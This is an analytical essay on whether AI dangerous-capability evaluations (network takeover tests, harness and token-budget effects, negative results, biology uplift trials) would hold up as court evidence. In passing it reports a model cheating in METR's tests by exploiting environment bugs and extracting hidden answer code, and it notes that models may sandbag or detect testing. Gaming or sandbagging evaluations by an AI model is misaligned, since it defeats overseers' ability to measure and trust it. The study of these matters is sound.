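The Last Ones is a 32-step task that runs from exploring a network to controlling all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in from outside. It works through a harness and may use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. A program grades each attempt by counting the steps completed. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

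Testers also decide how much feedback the model gets on its answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers let models submit up to 999 answers to the same task and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was right. In half of the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the extra submissions raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

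AISI gave similar feedback in its network tests, telling models only whether they had finished the task. This is fairly realistic, since attackers can usually tell when they control a machine. It would be much less realistic in a test about making a pathogen, where a user with a dozen candidate answers would have to try them in a laboratory to learn which one works.

A program can grade any task with a definite end state, such as a captured file. Testers often use another language model to grade open-ended answers. Carro and colleagues note that the grading model should ideally come from a different family than the model being tested, because models tend to rate their own family's output too highly.

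### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate at the lower end would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

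The two intervals overlap heavily, but Fisher's exact test is the proper way to compare the checkpoints. If the nine successes were distributed among the twenty attempts by chance alone, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers conventionally want a figure below 5% before they call a difference real. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

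An expert therefore could not use these two results alone to tell a judge that the newer checkpoint is the better attacker. The rest of AISI's testing would give her more evidence. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no model had completed it before. The ranking could matter if an official halted the newer checkpoint and left the older one in use, because the developer would ask what evidence justified treating them differently.

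Three completed attacks prove that the model can carry out the attack on this network, so an official who only needs to show that it is possible does not need a ranking. Even if the true success rate were at the bottom of the interval, someone who made ten attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). But that calculation assumes that a failed attempt does not make later ones less likely to succeed. Testers can reset a practice network after each attempt, whereas a real company might notice the first failed attack and lock the intruder out.

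The intervals also don't account for how much the success rate varies from one network to another. Every attempt was on the same network, so the results contain no information about this variation, and more attempts on that network would not provide any. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this problem. According to a summary by Future Ethics, evaluators often confuse a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) with its accuracy on questions of that kind in general. They also calculate confidence intervals by methods that don't fit the quantity they are estimating.

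### Repeating a run, reproducing it, and validity

AISI's ten attempts address repeatability, which is whether the same laboratory gets a consistent result when it reruns the same test. Reproducibility is whether a different laboratory gets a consistent result. A team without access to AISI's network could build a similar one from AISI's published description. This would be a weaker check on the original result, but it would show whether the finding extends beyond one network.

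Two laboratories can each get repeatable results from a method and still disagree with each other. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) describes a prominent 2016 case in which two leading DNA analysis programs reached different conclusions about the same sample. The paper also discusses eight validation studies of TrueAllele, one of the leading programs, that lacked independence. The chief executive of the company that makes TrueAllele co-wrote seven of them and was thanked for his guidance in the eighth.

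A test is valid if it measures the capability that someone claims it measures. In the test The Last Ones, no staff or software defend the systems, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it has access, and says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones.

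The obvious remedy is to add defenders to the tests. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organization RAND, argue that this is now necessary because models have become too capable for simpler settings. Adding defenders would make the tests more valid, but it would also make them expensive and could make the results harder to reproduce. Two laboratories that used the same network and model might get different results because one had hired better defenders.

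An official also needs a different kind of validity from the one safety researchers usually discuss. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) considers developers who want to show that a model is safe. For that purpose, failing the practice task must mean that the model cannot do the real one. For an official who wants to halt a model, passing the practice task must mean that the model can do the real one. A practice network without defenders might do well on the first requirement and badly on the second, since a model that cannot take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one, but a model that can might still fail against defenders.

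### How testers' choices change a score

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task models can complete, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different time horizons from one set of attempts. The model cheated unusually often, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) gives the results for tasks that the model completes half the time:

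| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A developer fighting an order would cite the 11.3-hour figure and would have a good argument, because it comes from METR's usual method. An official might fairly answer that a model that breaks into its own test to find the answers has shown some skill at hacking. But that is evidence of a different capability, and the 270-hour figure is still not a measurement of the one being tested.

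METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In court, the developer's or the government's lawyer could make METR's witness defend that conclusion separately, since the time-horizon test does not support it.

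The choice of harness can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games are harmless, but they provide an unusually clean measure of how much a harness affects a score. The Standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, lets a model carry notes from one move to the next but discards the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and summarizes long conversations instead of relying on notes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning setting at "none".

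OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarized its history. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, so ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are useful outside support.

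Careless readers can easily draw false comparisons from such results. The figures that spread after Astra's launch were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this mistake. An official could make it too, and cross-examination would discredit a finding that a new model was thirteen times as capable as the last one.

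An official comparing models should use scores from the same harness. To support a claim about what an attacker could do with one model, she should use the best harness that attackers could plausibly get. A developer could hardly object to a test that uses its own recommended settings, and OpenAI says it uses these two settings in its products.

Scores also depend on the token budget, which limits how much text a model can process and generate during a test. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points. On one programming benchmark, nearly doubling an already large limit added 0.3 points. All ten models they examined on 71 hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range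 of budgets. This would also help a court, because low-budget results indicate what ordinary criminals could afford to do with a model, and high-budget results indicate what a foreign government could do.

Testers sometimes deliberately limit a model in ways that lower its score. AISI calculates time horizons for hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, because without it the newest models succeed too often for the calculation to be possible. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Its longer estimates rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. It has timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates of how long the others take.

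Faulty tasks can raise or lower a score. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults. Some tests rejected correct work for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could also recite parts of some problems or their solutions, which it had presumably seen in training. The strict tests lowered scores and the memorized answers raised them, and no one can tell from the total score how far these errors cancel out.

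OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set of coding tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, and later retracted that advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human oversight found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%), and human engineers found them in 249 (34.1%). The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If both counts are roughly right, these models must have passed faulty tasks amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the set. Some faulty tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

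Although neither set tests for a dangerous capability, the audits are a good model for tests that do, because they measured how often the grading was wrong. If the government's case rested on several hundred automated tasks, the developer's lawyers would ask whether anyone had measured how often those tasks were graded incorrectly.

### Forensic science and known samples

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in forensic science. For decades, examiners told juries that a bullet came from a particular gun or a bite mark from a particular person, often without evidence of how frequently such conclusions were wrong. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers, reviewed these methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). It proposed that a method should have "foundational validity", which requires empirical studies showing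 that the method is "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate".

PCAST said in a later addendum that the only way to establish the validity of a method that relies heavily on human judgment is to measure how often examiners get the right answer. It called this a black-box test because researchers look only at the examiners' answers, not at how they reach them. In one such study, by the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, 218 firearms examiners compared cartridge cases, and the researchers knew which gun had fired each one. Examiners wrongly declared a match 22 times. That is 1 in 66 of the comparisons between cases from different guns on which they gave a firm answer, or 1 in 99 if inconclusive answers are included. The error rate depends on how researchers count inconclusive answers, just as METR's results depend on how it counts cheating attempts.

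In a presentation to a national commission, PCAST counted two methods that clear tests had shown to be reliable, one with a single properly designed study, and three with no tests at all. In a reply for Texas prosecutors, Kaminar objected that the council claimed to leave admissibility to the courts while setting its own thresholds for it.

Judges mostly continued to admit firearms comparisons, but some restricted what examiners could say. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that an examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The studies did not support that degree of certainty, but they could support testimony that the marks were consistent with his gun. A judge could limit an AI evaluator's testimony in the same way.

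To measure error rates as the firearms researchers did, AI evaluators would need samples for which they know the right answer. The graders are the easiest place to start. Researchers could collect records of attempts they know to be real successes, failures or cheating, mix them together, and measure how often graders misjudge them. This would be cheap and lawful, and it would directly address the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol. But it would measure errors only in the first step of the official's argument, the claim that the model got this result.

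Samples for checking the second step, from the result to a capability, are harder to find. Testers can check that a test does not pass every model by running it on old models that almost certainly cannot carry out a long attack. To measure how often testing misses an ability, they could train a model to conceal one and see whether a testing team finds it. NIST has started a program that tests models on blind data, which developers cannot have seen in advance. It will begin with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Blind data makes it harder for models to rely on memorized answers, but testers still know only the right answer to each question, not whether the model is dangerous.

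Real networks whose owners consent to an attack would probably be the best samples for measuring a test's error rate. Companies regularly pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Researchers could run several models on practice networks, then let the same models attack the networks of volunteer companies under supervision, and count how often success in practice predicted success on a real system. AISI plans to track how well AI-assisted penetration testing works on real systems, which could supply some of this data. Volunteers might not be typical, since a company that invites an attack may have better security than most, and no hospital would agree to be shut down for a test. But even a study of 50 companies would give judges an estimate of the error rate, which they don't have now.

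For biological weapons, the equivalent experiment would be unlawful and extremely dangerous. Evaluators have to use harmless substitutes for the real task, so their error rate for that task may remain unknown.

### Current measurement standards

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, called AI 800-2. In its request for comments, open until March 31, 2026, CAISI wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge" (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). A developer challenging an order could cite that statement in its favor.

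Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged the center to consider research on how reliably AI agents perform. In August, NIST (2026) invited comments on another draft, AI 200-2, from evaluators and people who use evaluation reports. Its examples of users included procurement specialists and business decision-makers, but not lawyers or judges.

Governments have also tested AI agents jointly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include CAISI and AISI. These joint tests were mainly meant to improve testing methods, and they are the closest thing the field has to a trial of the same test in different laboratories. In February 2026, NIST (2026) announced that the network had reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations.

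The network's best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) followed in July, but it leaves out most of what an emergency order would depend on. It excludes red-teaming, the interpretation of results, and agent tests such as The Last Ones. It says many of its practices also apply to agent tests, but refers readers to other guidance on them, including a protocol from METR. The government could therefore use the document to show that its testers ran a benchmark properly, but would have to look elsewhere for an agreed way to infer danger from the score.

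In the meantime, much of the practical standardization comes from shared software. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment in Inspect, a program developed by AISI that anyone can use. When two laboratories use the same program and publish their settings, a third laboratory can at least see where their tests differed.

### Automated scores and the *Daubert* factors

*Kumho Tire* directs judges to the particular conclusion that an expert wants to present, so the same test can do well on the *Daubert* factors for one claim and badly for another. AISI's network results illustrate this:

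| Factor | Claim: the model took over this practice network | Claim: the model could take over a defended hospital network |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Strong, if another team can get the model and the network | Testable in principle, but this test did not include defenders |
| Peer review and publication | Moderate: AISI has described the network in a research paper, but announced the results in blog posts | Weak: neither the paper nor the posts compare results on the network with attacks on real ones |
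| Error rate | Probably low, since logs can confirm each takeover, but AISI has not published a figure | Unknown |
| Standards and controls | Moderate: AISI reported the token limit and the number of attempts, but official guidance on agent tests is still thin | Weak: the joint international guidance does not cover how to interpret results |
| General acceptance | Strong: few specialists would dispute that a completed task shows the ability to do it | Weak: AISI and RAND both want tests with active defenders |

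A judge who followed this reasoning would probably let AISI's tester testify to the narrow claim. A missing error rate alone would probably not exclude the tester's testimony, because an error rate matters less when anyone can check the logs. The hospital claim would need a second expert, such as a penetration tester who knows how hospital networks differ from The Last Ones.

METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol would be weaker evidence, even for a narrow claim. A judge has little reason to admit a measurement as proof of the model's capability when the organization that took it says it isn't robust. METR's standard method, published intervals and explanation of its doubts do count in its favor. An official could still use the measurement to prove the more modest claim that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

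## Negative results and under-elicitation

A developer fighting an emergency order will usually want to show the judge a test that its model failed. Suppose the developer hires its own team, which runs the model ten more times on the practice network, and the model never takes control. These ten failures prove less than the official's six successes in ten, which show that the model can do the task. The failures show only that it didn't do the task on those attempts, with the tools and budget it had.

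### What a run of failures rules out

If a model has the same chance, p, of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 26% for 10 attempts and 3% for 100. To claim a success rate below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

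Even a low upper bound on a model's success rate may not be reassuring if attackers can keep trying. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). So 100 failures in testing cannot rule out a model that would very likely succeed at least once for an attacker who also tried 100 times.

| Test attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
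|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To bring the worst-case estimate of the attacker's chance of success down to 5%, the developer needs about 58 failed test attempts for every try it expects the attacker to make. The true success rate could be zero. The calculation assumes that the attacker can start afresh each time. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) notes that he can do this with a program on his own computer, but not with a login page that locks accounts after a few wrong guesses.

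Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turns this reasoning into a formal test. The model's success rate must stay below a safety threshold, p₀. The evaluator presumes that the true rate is at least p₀, and drops that presumption only if the model succeeds so rarely in n independent attempts that a rate of p₀ would be hard to believe.

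A test's power is how often it would clear a model that deserves to be cleared. With a threshold of 3%, 99 attempts are enough to clear a model, but only if every attempt fails. A model with a true success rate of 1% would pass that test only 37% of the time. Developers therefore have their own reason to pay for larger tests.

Evaluators can check the evidence after each attempt and stop when it is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. Testing for several capabilities takes more attempts, because each test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by mistake. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the tests. To clear a model of ten capabilities at the 3% threshold, a developer would need 174 straight failures on each instead of 99.

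Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the policy claims that accompanied them. A government lawyer could apply the same calculation to a developer's system card. But the calculation requires a value for p₀, and the FRONTIER Act's phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" does not specify one, so the parties would also have to argue over what it should be.

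Cost need not prevent evaluators from running many attempts, at least on short hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing firm Irregular, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 3,000 attempts at one task would cost about $30,000. Low prices also help attackers. If 100 attempts at $10 each all fail, the upper bound on the success rate still allows for an attacker to succeed about once for every $340 spent.

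These calculations also don't cover tasks that differ from the ones tested. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) proves that a limited number of tests can establish a model's average performance on a known distribution of tasks, however the model works inside. A claim about twenty kinds of network with nothing in common can take roughly twenty times as much testing as a claim about one, though far less if the networks overlap. Claims about the worst case are much harder to establish. A model could fail every task the evaluator tries and succeed on a small set that she never tries, and Wu and colleagues show that in general no feasible amount of testing from outside can exclude this. The proof covers broad classes of possible models, including ones that nobody would build, so it doesn't show that real models have such pockets of ability. It does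 mean that an expert who testifies that a model "cannot" attack any hospital needs something besides test scores, such as knowledge of how the model works.

### Why more attempts do not cure under-elicitation

If every attempt has the same handicap, further attempts only measure the handicapped model more precisely. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a team had run the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview a thousand times with a limit of 20 million tokens per attempt, it would presumably have recorded a thousand failures and calculated an upper bound of 0.3% on its success rate. With 100 million tokens, the same checkpoint took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts.

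AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and officials probably fear a long attack on a whole network most. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of hacking tasks that the best current models can complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to 14. In the joint study with Irregular, the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

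A developer could truthfully say that longer attempts had stopped raising scores and still have missed a large gain from using the same tokens differently. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, scores rose by only about 0.3 points. When they split the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average success rate rose from 50% to 78%.

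Attackers can also improve the model and its harness. Wei and colleagues tested an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 problems from a hacking competition for high-school students. They simulated an attacker who could make more attempts, allow more steps in each one, rewrite the instructions after a failure, retrain the model on its own successes, or redesign its workflow. With the equivalent of eight hours on one advanced graphics processor, and no outside data or stronger model, the score rose by more than 40%. The problems are easy by current standards, so the size of the gain may not carry over to harder attacks. The low cost matters more, because almost any serious attacker could afford that much computing time.

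An attacker with access to a stronger model could have it write the harness for a weaker one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tried this with GPT-5.4-mini on harmless puzzles about what different characters believe. The new harness improved the model's score in all 72 runs, by 0.275 on average. Gains were smaller for stronger models, which made fewer mistakes that a harness could correct. Whether a negative result for a small, cheap model holds therefore depends partly on which stronger models an attacker could use to write its harness.

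A model can score low on an evaluation because its safeguards make it refuse to answer, even if it has the relevant knowledge. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was preparing to publish. It scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer them. After they trained away the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, it scored higher than human experts.

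Models may also recognize that they are being tested or underperform on purpose, which AISI found some could do when told to.

### Admissibility and weight of a failed test

A judge would probably admit the developer's evidence of ten failed attempts if its expert claimed no more than that evidence supports. Even if the government has the burden of proving its case, Rule 702 requires the developer to show that its own expert's testimony is more likely than not reliable. Testimony that the model failed to take over the network in ten attempts, under stated conditions, should easily meet that standard. But a judge probably should not admit testimony that the model is unable to attack networks unless the expert can explain why better tools or a larger budget would make no difference. Without that explanation, there would be the kind of gap between data and opinion that the Supreme Court criticized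 in *Joiner*. An agency does not have to apply this test, so both statements could go into its file, and the parties would argue about how much weight to give them.

Negative evidence can be very persuasive when there is enough of it. *Daubert* was about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that the plaintiffs blamed for birth defects. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused such defects. The manufacturer eventually won after an appeals court rejected the plaintiffs' experts. But those studies looked for the harm itself in people who had taken the drug, whereas an AI evaluator looks at a proxy for the harm. Unlike a pill, a model can also be made more capable by its users after the test.

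The developer's ten failures are least useful as evidence against a test that the model has already passed. If both teams had tested the same thing, a split as uneven as six successes for the official's team and none for the developer's would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. More likely, the teams used different versions, tools or budgets, and an attacker would naturally choose the setup that worked. The failures could still help if the developer's team had tested the public version with its safeguards on and the official's team had not. They would then be evidence about the risk to the public, which is the third step of the official's argument, but would not weaken the finding that the model has the capability.

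A negative result matters more when there is no positive one. In the earlier example, a dangerous model passes the network test 90% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time. A dangerous model therefore fails 10% of the time and a harmless one 70%, so a single failure divides the odds of danger by seven, while a pass only triples them. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that a poor score on their hacking exercises is strong evidence that the model lacks skills it would need for an unaided attack, although a good score does not prove that it is dangerous.

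Under-elicitation can remove most of that value. Suppose the testers use a poor harness that halves both pass rates, to 45% and 15%. A pass still triples the odds that the model is dangerous. But a dangerous model now fails 55% of the time and a harmless one 85%, so a failure reduces those odds by only about a third. A judge who began at even odds would put the probability of danger at 39% after a failure in the poor harness, compared with about 12% after a failure in the good one. The asymmetry between positive and negative results arises mostly because poor elicitation makes failures more common and much less informative, while passes become rarer but stay about as informative.

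### Who loses when elicitation is in doubt

Suppose a judge has heard all the evidence and puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 39%, because the model failed to complete the task in its only test, but the test used a poor harness. The government loses if it has to prove that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, but it might win under the FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" standard.

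The developer would lose under a rule that Barnett and Thiergart propose in *Declare and Justify*. Developers would have to list the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption of adequate elicitation, and justify them to outside experts. Barnett and Thiergart argue that development of high-risk systems should stop unless those assumptions hold "with very high probability". The judge in this example puts the probability that the model is harmless at 61%, which is well below that standard.

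The government cannot win just by discrediting the developer's tests, though. If cross-examination shows that a test the model failed was worthless, the judge returns only to what she believed before she heard about it. If she started with a 10% estimate that the model was dangerous, the poor test would have lowered it to about 7%, and ignoring the test would return it to 10%. An official who wants to halt a model that has never passed a dangerous capability test therefore needs other evidence, such as results from a closely related model or a real incident.

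Even a weak negative result can help the developer challenge an agency's decision on procedural grounds. Under *State Farm*, an official who has the developer's negative results in the file should explain why she doesn't trust them. Saying that the testers stopped at 10 million tokens, when scores on similar tasks are still rising at 50 million, is a good explanation that a judge could check, and a much stronger one than saying the testers might have missed something. If the explanation was inadequate, the judge could send the decision back to the agency but, unlike the European Commission, could not have the test repeated.

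### How a developer could document a credible negative result

Developers can fairly complain that someone can always say a better harness might exist, and no experiment can prove otherwise. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely sustain a coherent page of text. GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the paper says it is difficult to rule out later additions that would make even this system dangerous. If a court accepted this kind of doubt as sufficient, it would have to let officials halt any model they liked.

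Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can ever set an upper limit on a model's abilities, but they accept that evaluators assessing human misuse need to consider only the capabilities that people could draw out of it. If evaluators are better at drawing out capabilities than plausible attackers, their failure to find a dangerous one is informative. Evaluators may be able to retrain the model and test versions without safeguards, while the public has only a monitored service. Evaluators lose that advantage if someone steals the weights, and they may never have had it over a foreign intelligence agency. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable limit for models that act on their own against their developers' wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found.

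Lawmakers could write the limit into a statute. Wei and colleagues note that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered modified versions of a model if they were made with less than a set amount of computing. They also note that American tort law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications. Under either approach, the developer would be responsible for the cheap retraining in their experiment, but not for retraining by a hypothetical laboratory that spends billions.

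The gpt-oss tests are a good example of a negative result with explicit assumptions. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, data on harmful tasks and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods to get the refusal rate close to zero, trained the model to search the web for biology answers, and gave it extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind the experts. They also tried taking a vote among many answers, which didn't help.

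The retrained model still did worse than human experts at finding those errors. It beat OpenAI o3, an older model, by a single point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the "High" capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

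A government lawyer would have many questions about this. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the outcome, although SecureBio, a nonprofit, took part in a further set of biology tests, where the retrained model did about as well as o3. The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI's earlier conclusion that o3 was below the threshold, and if testers under-elicited o3 too, both conclusions could be wrong. The tests also assumed a budget in the millions, so they don't cover what the richest governments could do. These questions are specific enough for an expert to investigate, and a judge could decide how much each one matters.

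A developer preparing for litigation should also record how scores changed as testing effort increased. McFadyen and colleagues treat a score as nearly level when, at the limit of the test, it grows by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which means the last doubling of the budget adds less than about 0.3 points. AISI is working on similar "minimum informative budgets", which would indicate how much compute a test needs before a failure means much. It also wants evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, steps, cost and time.

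A developer that reports a negative result could log how many hours its specialists spent on the test harness, what they tried, and whether their last few weeks of work still raised the score. It should also run the finished harness on a model known to have the capability. If that model fails too, the harness can't detect the capability, and the negative result is not evidence that the tested model lacks it.

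Finally, the developer needs a margin of safety. *Safety Cases* argues that the claim that a model is unable to cause harm is conservative only if its results fall far short of danger, because later improvements in tools will narrow the gap. The Last Ones roughly illustrates this, because two models' scores leveled off before the end of the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview leveled off with most of the 32 steps completed, and took over the whole network in some attempts. A developer could reasonably base a defense on a plateau like Sonnet 4.5's. If its model had stopped one step short of taking over the network, a plateau would give little assurance, since an attacker would need to find only one more improvement.

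## Controlled trials of AI help to human novices

Researchers run uplift trials to learn how much a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. These trials differ from tests on a practice network, in which the model works alone.

The best of these trials copy the randomized trials that regulators expect for new drugs, so judges will find the design familiar. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. The control group shows how many people would have succeeded without AI. Researchers also name their main outcome in advance so they can't choose a more flattering one later.

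A randomized trial also gives a judge a known error rate, which most capability evaluations lack. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers will wrongly find an effect in at most 5% of trials where AI makes no difference. Statisticians can calculate how often the trial would miss an effect of a given size. But these figures don't cover the risk that the volunteers or the tasks were a poor guide to real attacks.

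### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

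From June to August 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions in a stocked laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group managed it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for each task:

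| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis pooling all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a modest loss to a large gain.

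### How each side would use the results

If the government halted a newer model because it could help novices make biological weapons, the developer would cite the trial's main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance and on which novices did slightly worse with AI. It would add that specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, and that the models ran without their safety classifiers, so the public versions should have helped even less.

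The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and the government would point to this result. It is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent, as anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the fourth. The cell culture results are better evidence. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without (p = 0.025).

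The developer's expert would answer that the researchers tested four tasks separately, and that if the 0.05 limit is divided among the four tests, each gets 0.0125, so 0.025 is too high. Hong and colleagues chose not to make this correction because they held that each task measures a different skill. Leaving out people with poor attendance also weakens the protection of random assignment, since the people who drop out may differ between the groups.

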